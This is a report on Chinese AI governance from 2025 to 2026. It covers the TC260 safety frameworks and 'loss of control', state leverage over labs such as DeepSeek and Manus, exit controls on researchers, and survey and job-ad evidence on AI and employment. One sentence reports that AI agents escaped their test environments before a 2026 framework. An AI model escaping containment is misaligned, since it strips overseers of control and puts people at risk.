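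Officials grade a risk by how intelligent the system is, what it is used for and how widely it is used, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025). A very capable model could therefore rank as a serious risk because of its abilities as well as its use. TC260 left the details to a later standard and to each industry's regulators.

The drafters also used "loss of control" for a different danger, the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. In that case, the model may be doing exactly what a terrorist asks. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua University's centre for international security (CISS), found no established definition of the term in Chinese writing on AI. It distinguished between a machine that stops following rules or human wishes and people losing the ability to manage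 it. Counting how often the phrase occurs in official texts would therefore exaggerate the attention officials pay to AI that acts on its own.

### "AI breaking loose"

The strongest language came from expert commentaries that the CAC published on its website to explain version 2.0. Reuters reported that one expert wrote that the new principle was meant to guard against risks to human survival and development, and referred to a possible scenario of "AI breaking loose". According to *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), Hong Yanqing, a cybersecurity specialist at the Beijing Institute of Technology, interpreted the principle in nearly the same terms. Hong also considered the attention to extreme risks one of the most important changes in the new version.

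In another commentary on the site, Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, wrote that the logic of governance had made a "major leap" from preventing risks in general to keeping the technology under human control. He also listed the long-term survival of humanity as a bottom line, next to national security and social stability.

These are experts' interpretations and do not bind the CAC. But the CAC chose to publish them in Chinese for a domestic audience, so the idea that AI might endanger humanity was by then acceptable on a regulator's website. A report for the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, contains a similar warning. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, Zeng Yi led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, and the report warns of risks to "even human survival" and of losing control as AI nears superintelligence.

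### What companies had to do by the end of 2025

Both frameworks are guidance. The CAC's announcement calls version 2.0 a technical document of the standards committee, and a company that ignores it breaks no law. Sheehan and Singer compare it to the risk management framework from NIST, the American standards agency, but expect Chinese officials to turn theirs into binding standards much faster.

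By the end of 2025, China had put version 1.0 into practice mainly for AI-generated content. In January, TC260 published a draft plan of 24 current and future standards for carrying it out. Those on labelling AI-generated material were finished within months and took effect. Labels help people recognise fake videos but don't restrain the systems that make them. TC260 also proposed a guide to building "guardrails" against loss of control, but Concordia AI could not establish whether anyone was writing it.

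The other new texts added little:

- **Emergency response.** TC260's practice guidelines of September 2025 explain how companies should prepare for AI incidents, grade them on four levels and report the significant ones. They cover harmful content, data breaches and cyberattacks. Loss of control is missing, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.
- **Cybersecurity Law.** The AI article of October 2025 creates no new duties for developers.
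- **A general AI law.** The legislature's Standing Committee promised only to strengthen its research on AI legislation in 2025. Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a third version of their model law, with protection for whistleblowers, but it had no official status.

By the end of the year, no binding duty specifically addressing loss of control was in force. The chatbot rules did not cover research and internal use, so a laboratory could run a powerful model in-house without showing a regulator that people could stop it.

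### Sincere concern or diplomatic language

Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, argues that the concern is sincere. His *Time* article, cited in The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, is titled "China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S." He and his colleague Kwan Yee Ng had discussed China's record in Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), whose introduction describes the Chinese government as well aware of the risks and working on them. Tse signed the Shanghai Consensus, and Concordia AI wrote a risk management framework with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, so he has a stake in the cooperation he recommends.

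Much of the evidence for his view comes from documents meant for Chinese readers. Officials added AI to the national emergency plan, and Xi spoke to the Politburo about its risks. TC260 released both frameworks at a domestic cybersecurity event and began writing standards based on them. Specialists close to the security services also discussed the risks. Li Yan of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading national security think tank, warned in a 2025 interview that humans could lose control of advanced, self-learning AI. She sharply criticized the United States in the rest of the interview.

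Patrick Zhang, who writes the newsletter Geopolitechs, put more weight on China's international ambitions. He titled his analysis of version 1.0 "China Unveils AI Safety Governance Framework to Lead Global Standards", and later described that version as a "declaration" of goals and principles, but he regarded version 2.0 as a more practical "instruction manual". He wrote that the government had grown cautious about binding rules, that academic debate had little influence on policy, and that the CAC used the yearly frameworks to keep its influence.

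Parts of the official record support the diplomatic reading. TC260 opened version 1.0 by presenting it as a way to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's 2023 diplomatic proposal, and issued an official English translation. It listed export restrictions by "certain countries" among the safety risks, a complaint plainly aimed at American limits on chip sales. At Davos in January 2025, Ding Xuexiang, one of China's seven top leaders, called unchecked AI competition a "gray rhino", a likely but neglected danger, and compared safety to the brakes a driver needs before accelerating. Such a warning also suits a country that wants its rival to slow down or lift its export controls.

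Sheehan and Singer concluded that version 2.0 was not written mainly for foreigners. They noted that the following week China presented a different initiative at the United Nations, on spreading AI through other countries' economies. But they described Beijing's earlier statements on safety as "predominantly symbolic rhetoric" and suggested that the new technical detail might be giving those statements real weight.

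Their judgement fits the frameworks better than either simple reading. Diplomacy explains more of CnAISDA's early work, because its founders launched it abroad as a partner for foreign institutes and no official confirmed its backing for five months. Sincere concern also doesn't show how much the government would give up for safety. Sheehan and Singer found that in 2025 it gave development more weight than risk in both words and practice, and none of its binding rules required a company to delay a model because people might lose control of it. TC260 wrote a third framework in 2026, after AI agents had escaped from their test environments.

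## 2025 and 2026: private AI laboratories become strategic assets

Most of China's leading AI models come from private companies, which regulators treated much like other internet businesses until 2025. That changed after DeepSeek, the Hangzhou laboratory of hedge-fund billionaire Liang Wenfeng, released the open-weight reasoning model R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek said its models rivalled the best American ones at a much lower cost. Its chatbot topped app store rankings, according to the Australian magazine Information Age.

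On 17 February 2025 Xi met private entrepreneurs in Beijing. It was the first high-level meeting of its kind since 2018, according to Yicai's *China Holds First High-Level Symposium on Private Economy in Six Years* (2025). Six guests spoke, including the heads of Huawei, the carmaker BYD and the robot maker Unitree. Liang and Alibaba's founder Jack Ma were in the audience, according to Global Times' *Xi urges healthy, high-quality development of private sector*. Ma had been out of public view since November 2020, when the share sale of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, collapsed. RIETI, a Japanese research institute, took Liang's presence as evidence that AI had become a core part of national strategy.

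Xi promised the entrepreneurs fair access to markets, easier financing and action against arbitrary fines and inspections. According to Xinhua's *Xi urges healthy, high-quality development of private sector* (2025), he hoped they would "dedicate themselves to serving the nation", and warned that illegal activity by any company would be punished. Xinhua's account does not mention AI, so the meeting's only link to the technology is its guest list.

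### Why officials compare AI researchers to nuclear scientists

China has long restricted foreign travel by nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives of state companies, who mostly work for the state. Some state companies keep their senior staff's passports. Many of the country's best AI engineers, by contrast, made their names at technology giants and private start-ups after ChatGPT appeared, according to *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report published by The Straits Times in May 2026. Officials had come to see these engineers as strategic assets, but the state had no control over them as an employer.

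According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (Timsina, 2025), officials also feared that experts might reveal confidential information about China's progress while abroad. Another fear was that the United States might have executives detained as bargaining chips, as Canada had detained a Huawei executive at Washington's request. American salaries were also a threat. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that US technology companies were offering tens or hundreds of millions of dollars.

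The comparison with nuclear scientists is imperfect because weapons research is secret, while DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to download. Travel controls can protect only what researchers have not published, such as failed experiments, training methods and plans for the next model.

### State money

Regulators could already hold up a chatbot through the registration process. An investment can also give the state a vote inside the company.

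DeepSeek took no outside money until 2026. In early April of that year, press reports put its fundraising target at $300 million and its valuation at $10 billion. By early May, the target had risen to as much as $4 billion and the valuation to $50 billion, according to Tech Times' *China's State AI Fund Backs DeepSeek in Up-to-$4 Billion Round* (2026). Liang said he sought the investment to offer employees shares, because rivals were recruiting his researchers. One of them, Luo Fuli, had left to lead the model team at the electronics company Xiaomi.

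The round closed in June at more than 50 billion yuan, about $7.4 billion, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*. Liang reportedly contributed about 20 billion yuan himself. Most other investors had to put their money into a partnership that he manages. They have no voting rights and cannot sell for five years.

The exception was the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, a state-backed fund of $8.8 billion set up in early 2025. It invested in DeepSeek directly, has voting rights and can sell its stake at any time, according to The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises USD 7 bln in debut funding round*. These terms come from press reports that Reuters could not independently verify, and DeepSeek did not comment.

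Neither outlet gives the size of the state fund's stake, so it is unclear how much its votes count. Liang still runs the company, and *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reported that he remained committed to artificial general intelligence. On the reported terms, though, the fund was the only outside investor with a formal vote.

In October 2026 DeepSeek raised nearly $16 billion from technology companies and some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. *DeepSeek erhält 12 Mrd. Dollar für KI-Entwicklung*, in the Austrian magazine trend, put the figure at $12 billion.

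### Chips, computing and government customers

The documents on chips, computing and government customers are mainly instructions to officials. Xi's April 2025 speech to the Politburo and Chongqing's plan to 2030 show that the government wants to support AI companies with cheaper inputs and public contracts, but they do not show how much any one laboratory receives.

The evidence of pressure to buy Chinese chips is less direct. In May 2026 Information Age quoted President Trump as saying that Beijing had refused to let companies buy Nvidia's H200 chips because "they want to develop their own". Trump had an interest in blaming Beijing, since Washington also restricts chip sales to China. Chinese manufacturers have 41% of the domestic market for AI accelerators, the chips that train and run models, according to figures from the research company IDC cited in The Decoder's *China reportedly now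 requires top AI researchers to get permission*. That share reflects American restrictions and ordinary commercial choices as well as any pressure from Beijing.

DeepSeek's decisions fit the government's aims. Its V4 model, released in April 2026, runs on Huawei chips, and according to Trend the company is also building a programming environment for Huawei's AI processors. That software could make it easier for other Chinese developers to stop using Nvidia. Alibaba designs its own chips.

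In May, Tech Times reported that the state chip fund Big Fund III, whose earlier investments included the chipmaker SMIC, was taking part in DeepSeek's first funding round. It would have been the fund's first known investment in a Chinese developer of large language models. But the June reports on the final terms mention only the AI fund.

### Party organisations inside firms

The Communist Party's constitution calls for a Party organisation in any private company with at least three full Party members, and the Company Law requires companies to provide the conditions for its activities.

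Much less is known about what these organisations do in an AI laboratory. At the February 2025 meeting, Xi told private firms to follow "the modern corporate system with Chinese characteristics". In state-owned firms, that system includes Party leadership in corporate governance. In this speech, according to Xinhua, Xi linked it to shareholders' conduct, internal supervision and risk prevention. He did not mention Party cells, and neither his speech nor the Company Law gives them authority over a private laboratory's research.

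### Exit controls

The government tightened travel in four steps. Only the third is public, and the others come from press reports based on unnamed sources.

| Date | Measure | Who it covers | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Advice to avoid the United States and its allies unless a trip is essential; travellers report their plans beforehand and brief officials afterwards | Leading people in AI and other sensitive industries, such as robotics | Reported |
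| May 2026 | Official approval before travelling abroad | Selected founders, researchers and executives at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek | Reported |
| 15 September 2026 | Ministries may bar people from leaving for breaches of export or technology rules that may endanger industrial or technological security | Any Chinese citizen who commits such a breach | Published regulation |
| Late September 2026 | Official approval even for short trips | Spouses and children of some AI and chip executives | Reported |

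GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel* described warnings in 2025 from officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang, the province where DeepSeek is based. The warnings were not a formal ban. Some founders had apparently complied before the advice became public. The Wall Street Journal reported that one had cancelled an American trip in 2024 on instructions from Beijing, and that Liang had declined an invitation to the Paris AI summit in February 2025.

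By May 2026 some people needed approval before they could travel. Officials choose them by how important they judge each person to be to the country, rather than by rank or employer alone, according to The Straits Times. A relatively junior researcher could therefore need approval when a senior manager does not. Bloomberg's sources could not tell how many people the requirement would eventually cover. The industry ministry, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not respond to Bloomberg's questions.

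In September, officials began telling some founders and company heads that their families needed approval to travel too. The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026), also a Bloomberg report, described the affected executives as people whose work is considered paramount to state security. The families of nuclear scientists and state executives face similar limits. It was unclear whether the rule would cover the families of everyone on the list, which officials planned to lengthen. None of the reports gives a reason for including relatives, but an executive whose family has stayed in China is presumably more likely to return.

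The public regulation is narrower than these reported controls, since the approvals that Bloomberg described apply to people who have broken no rule. Article 4 of the *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (Xinhua, 2026) allows the commerce ministry and other central authorities to stop a citizen from leaving if that person has broken export control, technology trade or similar rules and may thereby endanger industrial or technological security. In a commentary for the law firm Han Kun, Song and Guan (2026) stress that a person's job or employer is not sufficient grounds for a ban, and that the regulation creates no general system of exit approval.

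Authorities must normally give the person a written explanation and tell them how to challenge the ban. Article 6 lets them withhold this information if disclosing it could affect national security or a criminal investigation. Mark Jia, a law professor at Georgetown University, warned that officials define national security so broadly that people could easily lose these protections, according to ETV Bharat's *China Can Block Citizens From Leaving The Country Over National Security* (2026). Unlike the other exit bans in the regulation, the one for technology breaches has no fixed maximum length.

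The National Immigration Administration rejected the criticism, saying that the regulation did not tighten normal travel policy and would not affect ordinary tourism, study or business (Global Times, *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won’t restrict normal activities*, 2026).

### The Manus case

Manus, a start-up whose AI agent has the same name, shows how far the state will go to keep a company it considers Chinese. Chambers and Partners' *Offshore shell onshore roots jurisdiction in the Meta Manus transaction* traces the company to Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, which Xiao Hong and his team set up in April 2022. Engineers there developed an early version of Manus, and a sister company in Singapore followed around 2023.

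Manus opened to invited users in March 2025. Within weeks Benchmark, an American venture capital firm, led a $75 million investment round. In mid-2025 the company moved its headquarters and most of its Chinese staff to Singapore, and it later stopped offering its service in China. Such moves are common among Chinese start-ups. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) explains that founders gain access to global investors and face fewer restrictions on data and exports.

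On 29 December 2025 the AI startup Manus announced that it was joining Meta. The companies never disclosed the price, which press estimates put at $2 billion to $3 billion. On 8 January the commerce ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on exports, data and investment. In March, authorities barred two of the co-founders from leaving China, according to Financial Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. Beijing had also called the deal a "conspiratorial" attempt to hollow out the country's technology base.

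On 27 April 2026 the office that reviews foreign investments for security risks, part of China's economic planning agency, the NDRC, ordered the parties to undo the deal. Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) reported the order in a single sentence. Zhou, a lawyer in Beijing, believes the order was probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign takeover in China's AI sector since the current review rules took effect in 2021.

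An American company had bought a Singaporean one, so the basis for China's authority was not obvious. The review rules work as follows:

1. The Foreign Investment Law covers investment in China made "directly or indirectly", which lets reviewers look at purchases abroad.
2. A foreign buyer must notify the office before taking control of a business in a sensitive field, such as key technologies or important internet services. Control includes strong influence over the business's staff, finances or technology, even without a majority of the shares.
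3. The office has 15 working days for a preliminary review, 30 for a general review and 60 for a special review, which it may extend.
4. If the special review finds an effect on national security, the office prohibits the deal. If the parties have already completed it, they must restore the earlier situation.

The law allows no appeal to a court or another government body. The office prohibited foreign acquisition of the Manus "project", without mentioning shares in a Singaporean company. Chambers and Partners infers that the office treated the technology, the team and their move abroad as one continuous matter that had begun in China. Xiao still held 28% of the Beijing company in early 2025.

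The security review is the only legal basis that officials confirmed. The commerce ministry had also mentioned export controls, data transfers and outbound investment, but it never announced that Manus had broken those rules. The analysis from Chambers and Partners cites a listed export-control item on AI interfaces that covers only technology designed for Chinese and minority languages, so it may not apply to Manus. Zhou thinks officials were seriously concerned about the export rules. The office published no reasons, so both lawyers had to infer them.

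The deal was hard to undo because Meta had already built Manus technology into its products. In June the start-up's early investors planned to buy it back, and Manus considered becoming a joint venture incorporated in China, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). The buyers, who included Tencent, ZhenFund and HongShan (formerly Sequoia China), paid $2 billion, according to Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026). Manus resumed independent operations on 1 September, with Xiao and his co-founders Zhang Tao and Ji Yichao in charge. Some users had to back up and restore their data. By October Manus was competing in China again, according to Yu's *Manus returns to China's AI agent race with US$500 million reset* (2026).

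A person briefed on the decision had told the Financial Times that, because finished deals are hard to reverse, it was mainly a warning against similar deals and a way to gain leverage before a summit between Xi and Trump. The buyback showed that Beijing could also enforce the order.

Other measures made it harder for companies to follow Manus abroad. The State Council had approved new rules on outbound investment ten days before the decision, and they took effect on 1 July, according to Reed Smith's *China strengthens oversight of overseas investment with new regulations on outbound investment* (2026). The securities regulator was also tightening rules on the use of offshore companies for share listings, according to Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* (2026). IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal* cited a report that Moonshot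 AI, StepFun and ByteDance needed government approval before accepting American investment. It also quoted the consultant Duncan Clark, who said founders now knew that companies started in China stay in China.

Officials did not describe the policy that way. The commerce ministry said it supported cross-border business that followed Chinese law. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, published a commentary whose title denied that the decision was a ban on AI companies going abroad.

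### Leaks and talent

Manus gave officials an example of the loss they feared. A team had developed a product in China, moved it abroad and sold it to an American company within about a year of its launch. Exit controls helped the government keep two founders in the country while it investigated. At advanced laboratories, they may protect knowledge that only a few people have.

A Chinese professor told Global Times that Australia and the United States can also refuse passports on security grounds. Those powers apply to people whose conduct is thought to threaten security, whereas Bloomberg's sources describe a list of people who were chosen because they are valuable and must ask permission for an ordinary trip.

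The Straits Times warned that the controls could also make it harder to recruit and retain staff, and that ambitious engineers might go abroad earlier in their careers, before they are important enough to be put on the list. Walsh said China had done a "very good job" of bringing researchers home, but that their trips home might now be "one way journeys". A Chinese researcher in California might stay there rather than risk losing the freedom to travel.

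None of these reports gives figures on how many researchers have left or decided not to return, so it is too early to measure the loss of researchers. The controls also don't stop domestic rivals from hiring a laboratory's staff. Luo Fuli didn't need to travel abroad to move from DeepSeek to Xiaomi, and Liang responded by raising money to offer his employees shares.

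## 2022 to 2026: what Chinese workers say about AI and their jobs

The government restricts travel by its best AI researchers because they are hard to replace, but many other Chinese workers fear that AI will replace them. In a 2025 survey, nearly half of adult internet users said they were afraid for their jobs, about the same share as in the United States. Since 2022, job advertisements for the occupations most exposed to AI have declined relative to those for other occupations, but the weak economy probably explains more of China's unemployment than AI does.

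### How many workers are worried

The most direct question comes from S&P Global's *Consumers in Asia-Pacific and the US fear AI-related job losses* (2026). In June 2025 the company asked 1,000 adult internet users in China whether they agreed with the statement "I am afraid that Artificial Intelligence (AI) could someday eliminate my job," and 47% agreed strongly or somewhat. In the United States 45% had agreed that March, a difference smaller than the Chinese survey's 3-point margin of error. Fear was more common in South Korea (67%) and India (68%).

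Only 9% of Chinese respondents aged 18 to 24 strongly agreed, compared with 22% of Americans of that age. Older Chinese respondents were more worried, with 55% of those aged 55 and over agreeing at least somewhat, compared with 35% of older Americans.

The consultancy PwC asked employees about their careers for its report *2024年期待与忐忑全球职场调研中国内地报告* (2024). *Job-hoppers show interest in AI* (Xu, 2025) reports a survey by the recruitment platform Zhaopin, and China Daily reported one by Fudan University's finance school. *How Chinese make sense of the AI future*, an essay in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, cites two more, by the Party newspaper People's Daily and by the research institute of the internet company Tencent.

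| Date | Respondents | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Mainland employees (PwC) | Will generative AI fundamentally affect your occupation within ten years? | 78% expected it to |
| March 2025 | 37,980 Zhaopin users | Would you move to a job in AI? | 57.2% were willing |
| 2025 | Young people (People's Daily) | Are you worried about "high-quality employment and the impact of AI technology"? | 71.59% were |
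| June 2025 | 1,000 adult internet users (S&P Global) | Are you afraid AI could someday eliminate your job? | 47% were |
| September 2025 | People whom Tencent's researchers interviewed, alongside a survey of over 3,000 internet users | Will AI devalue your professional skills? | Nearly 80% of interviewees were worried |
| April 2026 | 1,900 better-off families (Fudan) | Which jobs is AI most likely to replace? | Over 75% named factory workers, technicians, drivers and similar roles; about 73% named sales, marketing and customer service |

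These pollsters asked different people different questions, so the figures do not form a trend. The People's Daily figure also combines two worries and could include graduates who only wanted a better job.

The Ipsos AI Monitor, a yearly survey in about 30 countries, repeats its questions, but the Chinese results for 2025 may be missing from Ipsos' own reports. Ipsos supplied them separately for Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The signs that worry is growing are therefore indirect. ChinaTalk found them in Chinese search data and in jokes about AI replacing workers that spread widely in the first half of 2026. One joke began in 2025 with software called colleague.skill, whose developer promised to "distill" a co-worker so that the company could keep the person's abilities after they left. More people also have first-hand experience of the technology. The share of Chinese internet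 users who use generative AI tools rose by 23 percentage points in a year, according to S&P Global.

Tencent's researchers found that younger respondents reported more "occupational anxiety", while S&P Global found the most fear among the oldest. Both may be right, since a student can be anxious about choosing a career without expecting AI to eliminate it. Chinese people over 55 who answer online surveys are also probably unusual for their age.

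Every sample has weaknesses. Online panels lean towards urban and educated people and miss anyone who doesn't use the internet. Zhaopin surveyed people on its own site, many of whom were looking for work. The families Fudan surveyed were relatively wealthy, and some lived in Hong Kong and Macao. These families mostly expected AI to replace manual workers, although current AI tools do more office work than manual work.

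Some sponsors also have commercial interests. PwC sells advice on adapting to new technology, so it gains if workers and managers believe change is urgent. Tencent sells AI products and has more reason to play down anxiety, which makes its high figure more credible. Respondents may also hesitate to criticise a technology that the Party promotes, but People's Daily itself published a figure of over 70%, so worrying about AI and work is evidently not forbidden.

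### Why people are both hopeful and afraid

GovAI's research review *What does the public think about AI* reports that people in China are often more optimistic about AI in general than people in the United States and Britain. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of American adults who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026, when 9% were more excited than concerned. In Ipsos' 2026 survey of 32 countries, Americans were the most likely to think that AI would make their country's economy worse, according to *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*.

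Chinese workers, such as those in customer service, can expect AI to make the country richer and still fear losing their own jobs.

Using AI may lead Chinese workers both to value it and to fear it. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* reports that more than 80% of employees in China used AI at work at least semi-regularly in 2025, against 58% worldwide. Makridis's *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do* reports from Gallup surveys that American workers who use AI at least several times a week are more than twice as likely to fear losing their jobs within five years as those who use it a few times a month or year. Chinese workers may not react in the same way, since Gallup surveyed only Americans, and part of the link may arise because people in jobs that AI does well use it more.

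Many people also see AI as a way out of a poor job market. Shujing He, an analyst at the research firm Plenum in Beijing, finds much less hostility to AI in China than elsewhere. She told the Associated Press that people who fear replacement are often eager to try AI-based businesses of their own (ABC News, *Chinese workers worry over being replaced*, 2026). Yajun Zhang, a former manager at international organisations, started a one-person consultancy in March 2026. She uses AI agents for work that she says would otherwise need five people, according to The Wire China. A Malaysian supplier quoted her $6,000 and three weeks for a website, but she built one herself in three days with a $50 subscription. She called the period both "quite a cruel time" and, for her, a "golden era".

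Most Chinese workers also have jobs that a chatbot cannot do. ChinaTalk estimates, in what it calls a back-of-the-envelope calculation, that about 72% of China's workforce have jobs that require their physical presence, against 47% in the United States. Some experts estimate that around 50 million people are on some kind of government payroll. Those with a permanent post are very hard to dismiss. Office workers are probably overrepresented in online surveys, so the national share who fear for their jobs could be lower than 47%.

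### What workers describe

In 2026 Fei Zhaojun, a 40-year-old programmer, told the Associated Press that his boss in Beijing had asked him whether AI could soon replace human coders. Two weeks after that conversation, the company laid him off along with about 160 colleagues. Fei had doubted that AI could program perfectly, but he now thinks it can replace mid-level coders in most cases. He is taking a career break and making short videos about ordinary people's lives, but the videos do not earn him a living.

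The timing suggests that AI influenced the decision, but the story doesn't give the company's reasons. The causes are also hard to separate in a case that Sangdan and Tang report in *How AI Is Rewiring White-Collar Work in China*. A data analyst whom they call Wu Qiong automated her own reporting work at her boss's request. In April her employer eliminated her 50-person department and, by her estimate, laid off more than 60% of all staff. The company had turned from web development to AI a year earlier and had failed to make a profit, partly because its own AI costs kept rising. Automating her work made Wu easier to dismiss, but the company might have cut her job anyway. She moved to a manufacturing company for 30% less pay.

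Many workers have kept their jobs but earn less or do more:

- Du Qinchun, a translator in Chengdu, said pay in his industry had fallen by more than half over several years. Helping to train an AI translation model has brought him extra work for now.
- Li Meng, a pseudonym for a 35-year-old visual designer, found employers combining design, video editing, social media and AI image work in one post. They had cut the monthly salary from about 10,000 yuan ($1,472) to between 5,000 and 8,000 yuan.
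- Chen Yuxi, an actress in short online dramas, cut her fee by a third, but production teams offered her only half her old daily wage, according to The Star's *Sink or swim* (2026).

Chen's industry has changed unusually fast. As producers turned to AI-generated video, the number of live-action short dramas fell by about 75% in the first quarter of 2026 from a year earlier, according to Chinese media reports cited by the Associated Press.

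Chinese workers were already complaining of heavier workloads before the latest tools arrived. In July 2024 Chatham House, a British think tank, wrote that they reported more work and more stress because they had to satisfy both their managers and the software that measured them. Sangdan and Tang describe music platforms that dismissed their contractors because they believed AI could sort the songs. The remaining staff had to take on the work, and enquiries that once took five minutes began to take half a day.

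### Young people without jobs

Workers are worrying about AI in an already weak job market. Youth unemployment was around 10% in 2018 and climbed during the pandemic and the property crash. After the rate peaked in 2023, the statistics bureau stopped counting students looking for part-time or temporary work. Largely for that reason, the reported rate fell to 14.9%, according to *Disengaged Youth Threaten China's Great Rejuvenation*, an article on the Japanese site Nippon.com.

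| Month | Unemployment, ages 16 to 24 | Method |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 21.3% | Old, with students |
| December 2023 | 14.9% | New, without students |
| August 2025 | 18.9% | New |
| December 2025 | 16.5% | New |
| April 2026 | 16.3% | New |
| August 2026 | 18.9% | New |
| October 2026 | 17.2% | New |

The youth unemployment rate jumps every summer, when new graduates start looking for work, so each month's rate is comparable only with the same month in other years. Milliyet's *Çin'de genç işsizlik oranı eylülde azaldı* (2026) noted that the August rate was the same in 2025 and 2026. The share of Chinese industrial companies that said they used AI models and agents rose from 9.6% to 47.5% during 2025, according to the research firm IDC. The peak in youth unemployment therefore did not rise despite rapid adoption, although it might have fallen without AI.

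Unemployment is much lower among people over 30. In October 2026 the rate was 7.3% for those aged 25 to 29 and 3.9% for those aged 30 to 59, according to 聯合新聞網's *兩連降！大陸10月青年失業率降至17.2%* (2026), a Taiwanese news report on the official figures. The overall urban rate was 5.1%.

One reason for the gap is the number of people graduating from universities and colleges each year, which rose from 7.53 million in 2018 to 11.58 million in 2023 and about 12.7 million in 2026. In 2022, before ChatGPT could have had any effect, graduates of two- and four-year colleges already made up about 70% of unemployed people aged 20 to 24. Most graduates want office jobs, while factories are short of skilled technicians. Chinese households spend 17.1% of their income on education, according to ChinaTalk, partly in the hope that it will lead to the kind of office work that AI now threatens.

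Many people who lose a job or cannot find one start driving for ride-hailing or delivery apps. The Wire China describes Deng, a 38-year-old accountant in Beijing who delivers food by motorcycle between job interviews and posts an "unemployment diary" on social media. A state-owned securities firm had laid him off after he refused a 30% pay cut. In a year he had attended 27 interviews, and on a good day he earned 160 yuan ($24) from about 18 deliveries. Deng counts as employed under the usual international definition, so the unemployment rate leaves out people like him who have lost the work they trained for.

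Automation also threatens this refuge, so office workers replaced by chatbots could end up competing with robots for delivery work. Self-driving vehicles and drones could replace drivers and delivery workers, according to The Wire China's *China's Labor Market Braces for an AI Shock* (2026). The Associated Press reported in August 2026 that food delivery robots were spreading across the country, though humanoid robots were sorting parcels only on a small scale.

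### AI's effect on hiring

The largest study of Chinese job advertisements covers 752.6 million of them, posted on the five leading recruitment platforms between January 2022 and June 2026. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title*, measured how exposed each occupation is to AI in several steps:

1. A language model picked out the individual tasks and requirements in a sample of 2.31 million job descriptions.
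2. The researchers merged phrases with the same meaning, which left 44,479 distinct tasks, and gave each task a score for how far a language model could take it over.
3. They searched all the advertisements for these tasks. An occupation's exposure is the average score of its tasks, with the most frequently mentioned tasks counting most.

They then compared exposure with the change in each occupation's share of advertisements. The more exposed an occupation was, the more its share fell, with a slope of −1.33. The slope for broad categories of task was gentler, at −0.83. The mix of tasks hardly changed within the occupations that employers continued to advertise, so some of the exposed work survived in other jobs.

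The result held when the researchers gave each employer equal weight (−1.43) and when they counted each distinct description only once (−1.76). But across the whole market, the average exposure of advertised work fell by only about 0.012. On the same scale, the tasks of the lowest-paid production workers score about 0.17 and those of the best-paid about 0.48.

Advertisements are an imperfect measure of jobs, because an employer can post the same vacancy several times. The number of advertisements in the data also grew from 30 million in 2022 to 287 million in 2025, partly because Chen and colleagues expanded their coverage. They allowed for this by comparing shares within each platform. Their method does not show why the shares fell, and they write that a cyclical downturn, like new technology, would fit the pattern. If a slump hit software companies and marketing departments first, for example,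 exposed occupations would shrink even if AI had no effect.

In *人工智能大语言模型技术影响下的劳动力市场求职错配情况报告* (2025), Zhang Dandan and other economists at Peking University and Zhaopin compared occupations more and less exposed to AI before and after the release of ChatGPT. They used more than 1.62 million pairings of applicants and posts on Zhaopin from January 2021 to July 2025. For each standard deviation of extra exposure, roughly the typical gap between occupations, a post received on average 11.30 more applications after the release, and employers replied to a smaller share of them. The researchers suggest that applicants are drawn to occupations connected with AI, but a shortage of openings in those fields could also explain the figures.

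Among applications that received a favourable reply, the share in which the applicant had more education than the post required rose from 52.0% in 2021 to 64.9% in 2025. The share rose less in occupations exposed to AI, where it should have risen most if AI had been the main cause. The fastest growth was among people with only secondary or vocational schooling who were applying for posts with no educational requirement. This points to a general shortage of suitable jobs.

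Zhaopin's recent hiring figures suggest a stronger effect in a few occupations. In the first quarter of 2026, demand fell by 29% from a year earlier for editors, 23% for customer service staff and 21% for visual designers, according to Sangdan and Tang. Demand rose by 73% for roles requiring skills with large language models and by 81% for AI product managers. It isn't clear from these percentages whether there are as many new posts as lost ones.

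Demand for translators fell sharply in 2024 and was recovering by 2026. Li Qiang, vice president of Zhaopin, explained that companies now want one person to translate, negotiate and look after clients. He expects some companies eventually to keep only 40% of their core staff as full-time employees. Zhaopin earns its money from recruitment, so it benefits when people change jobs.

### AI or the weak economy

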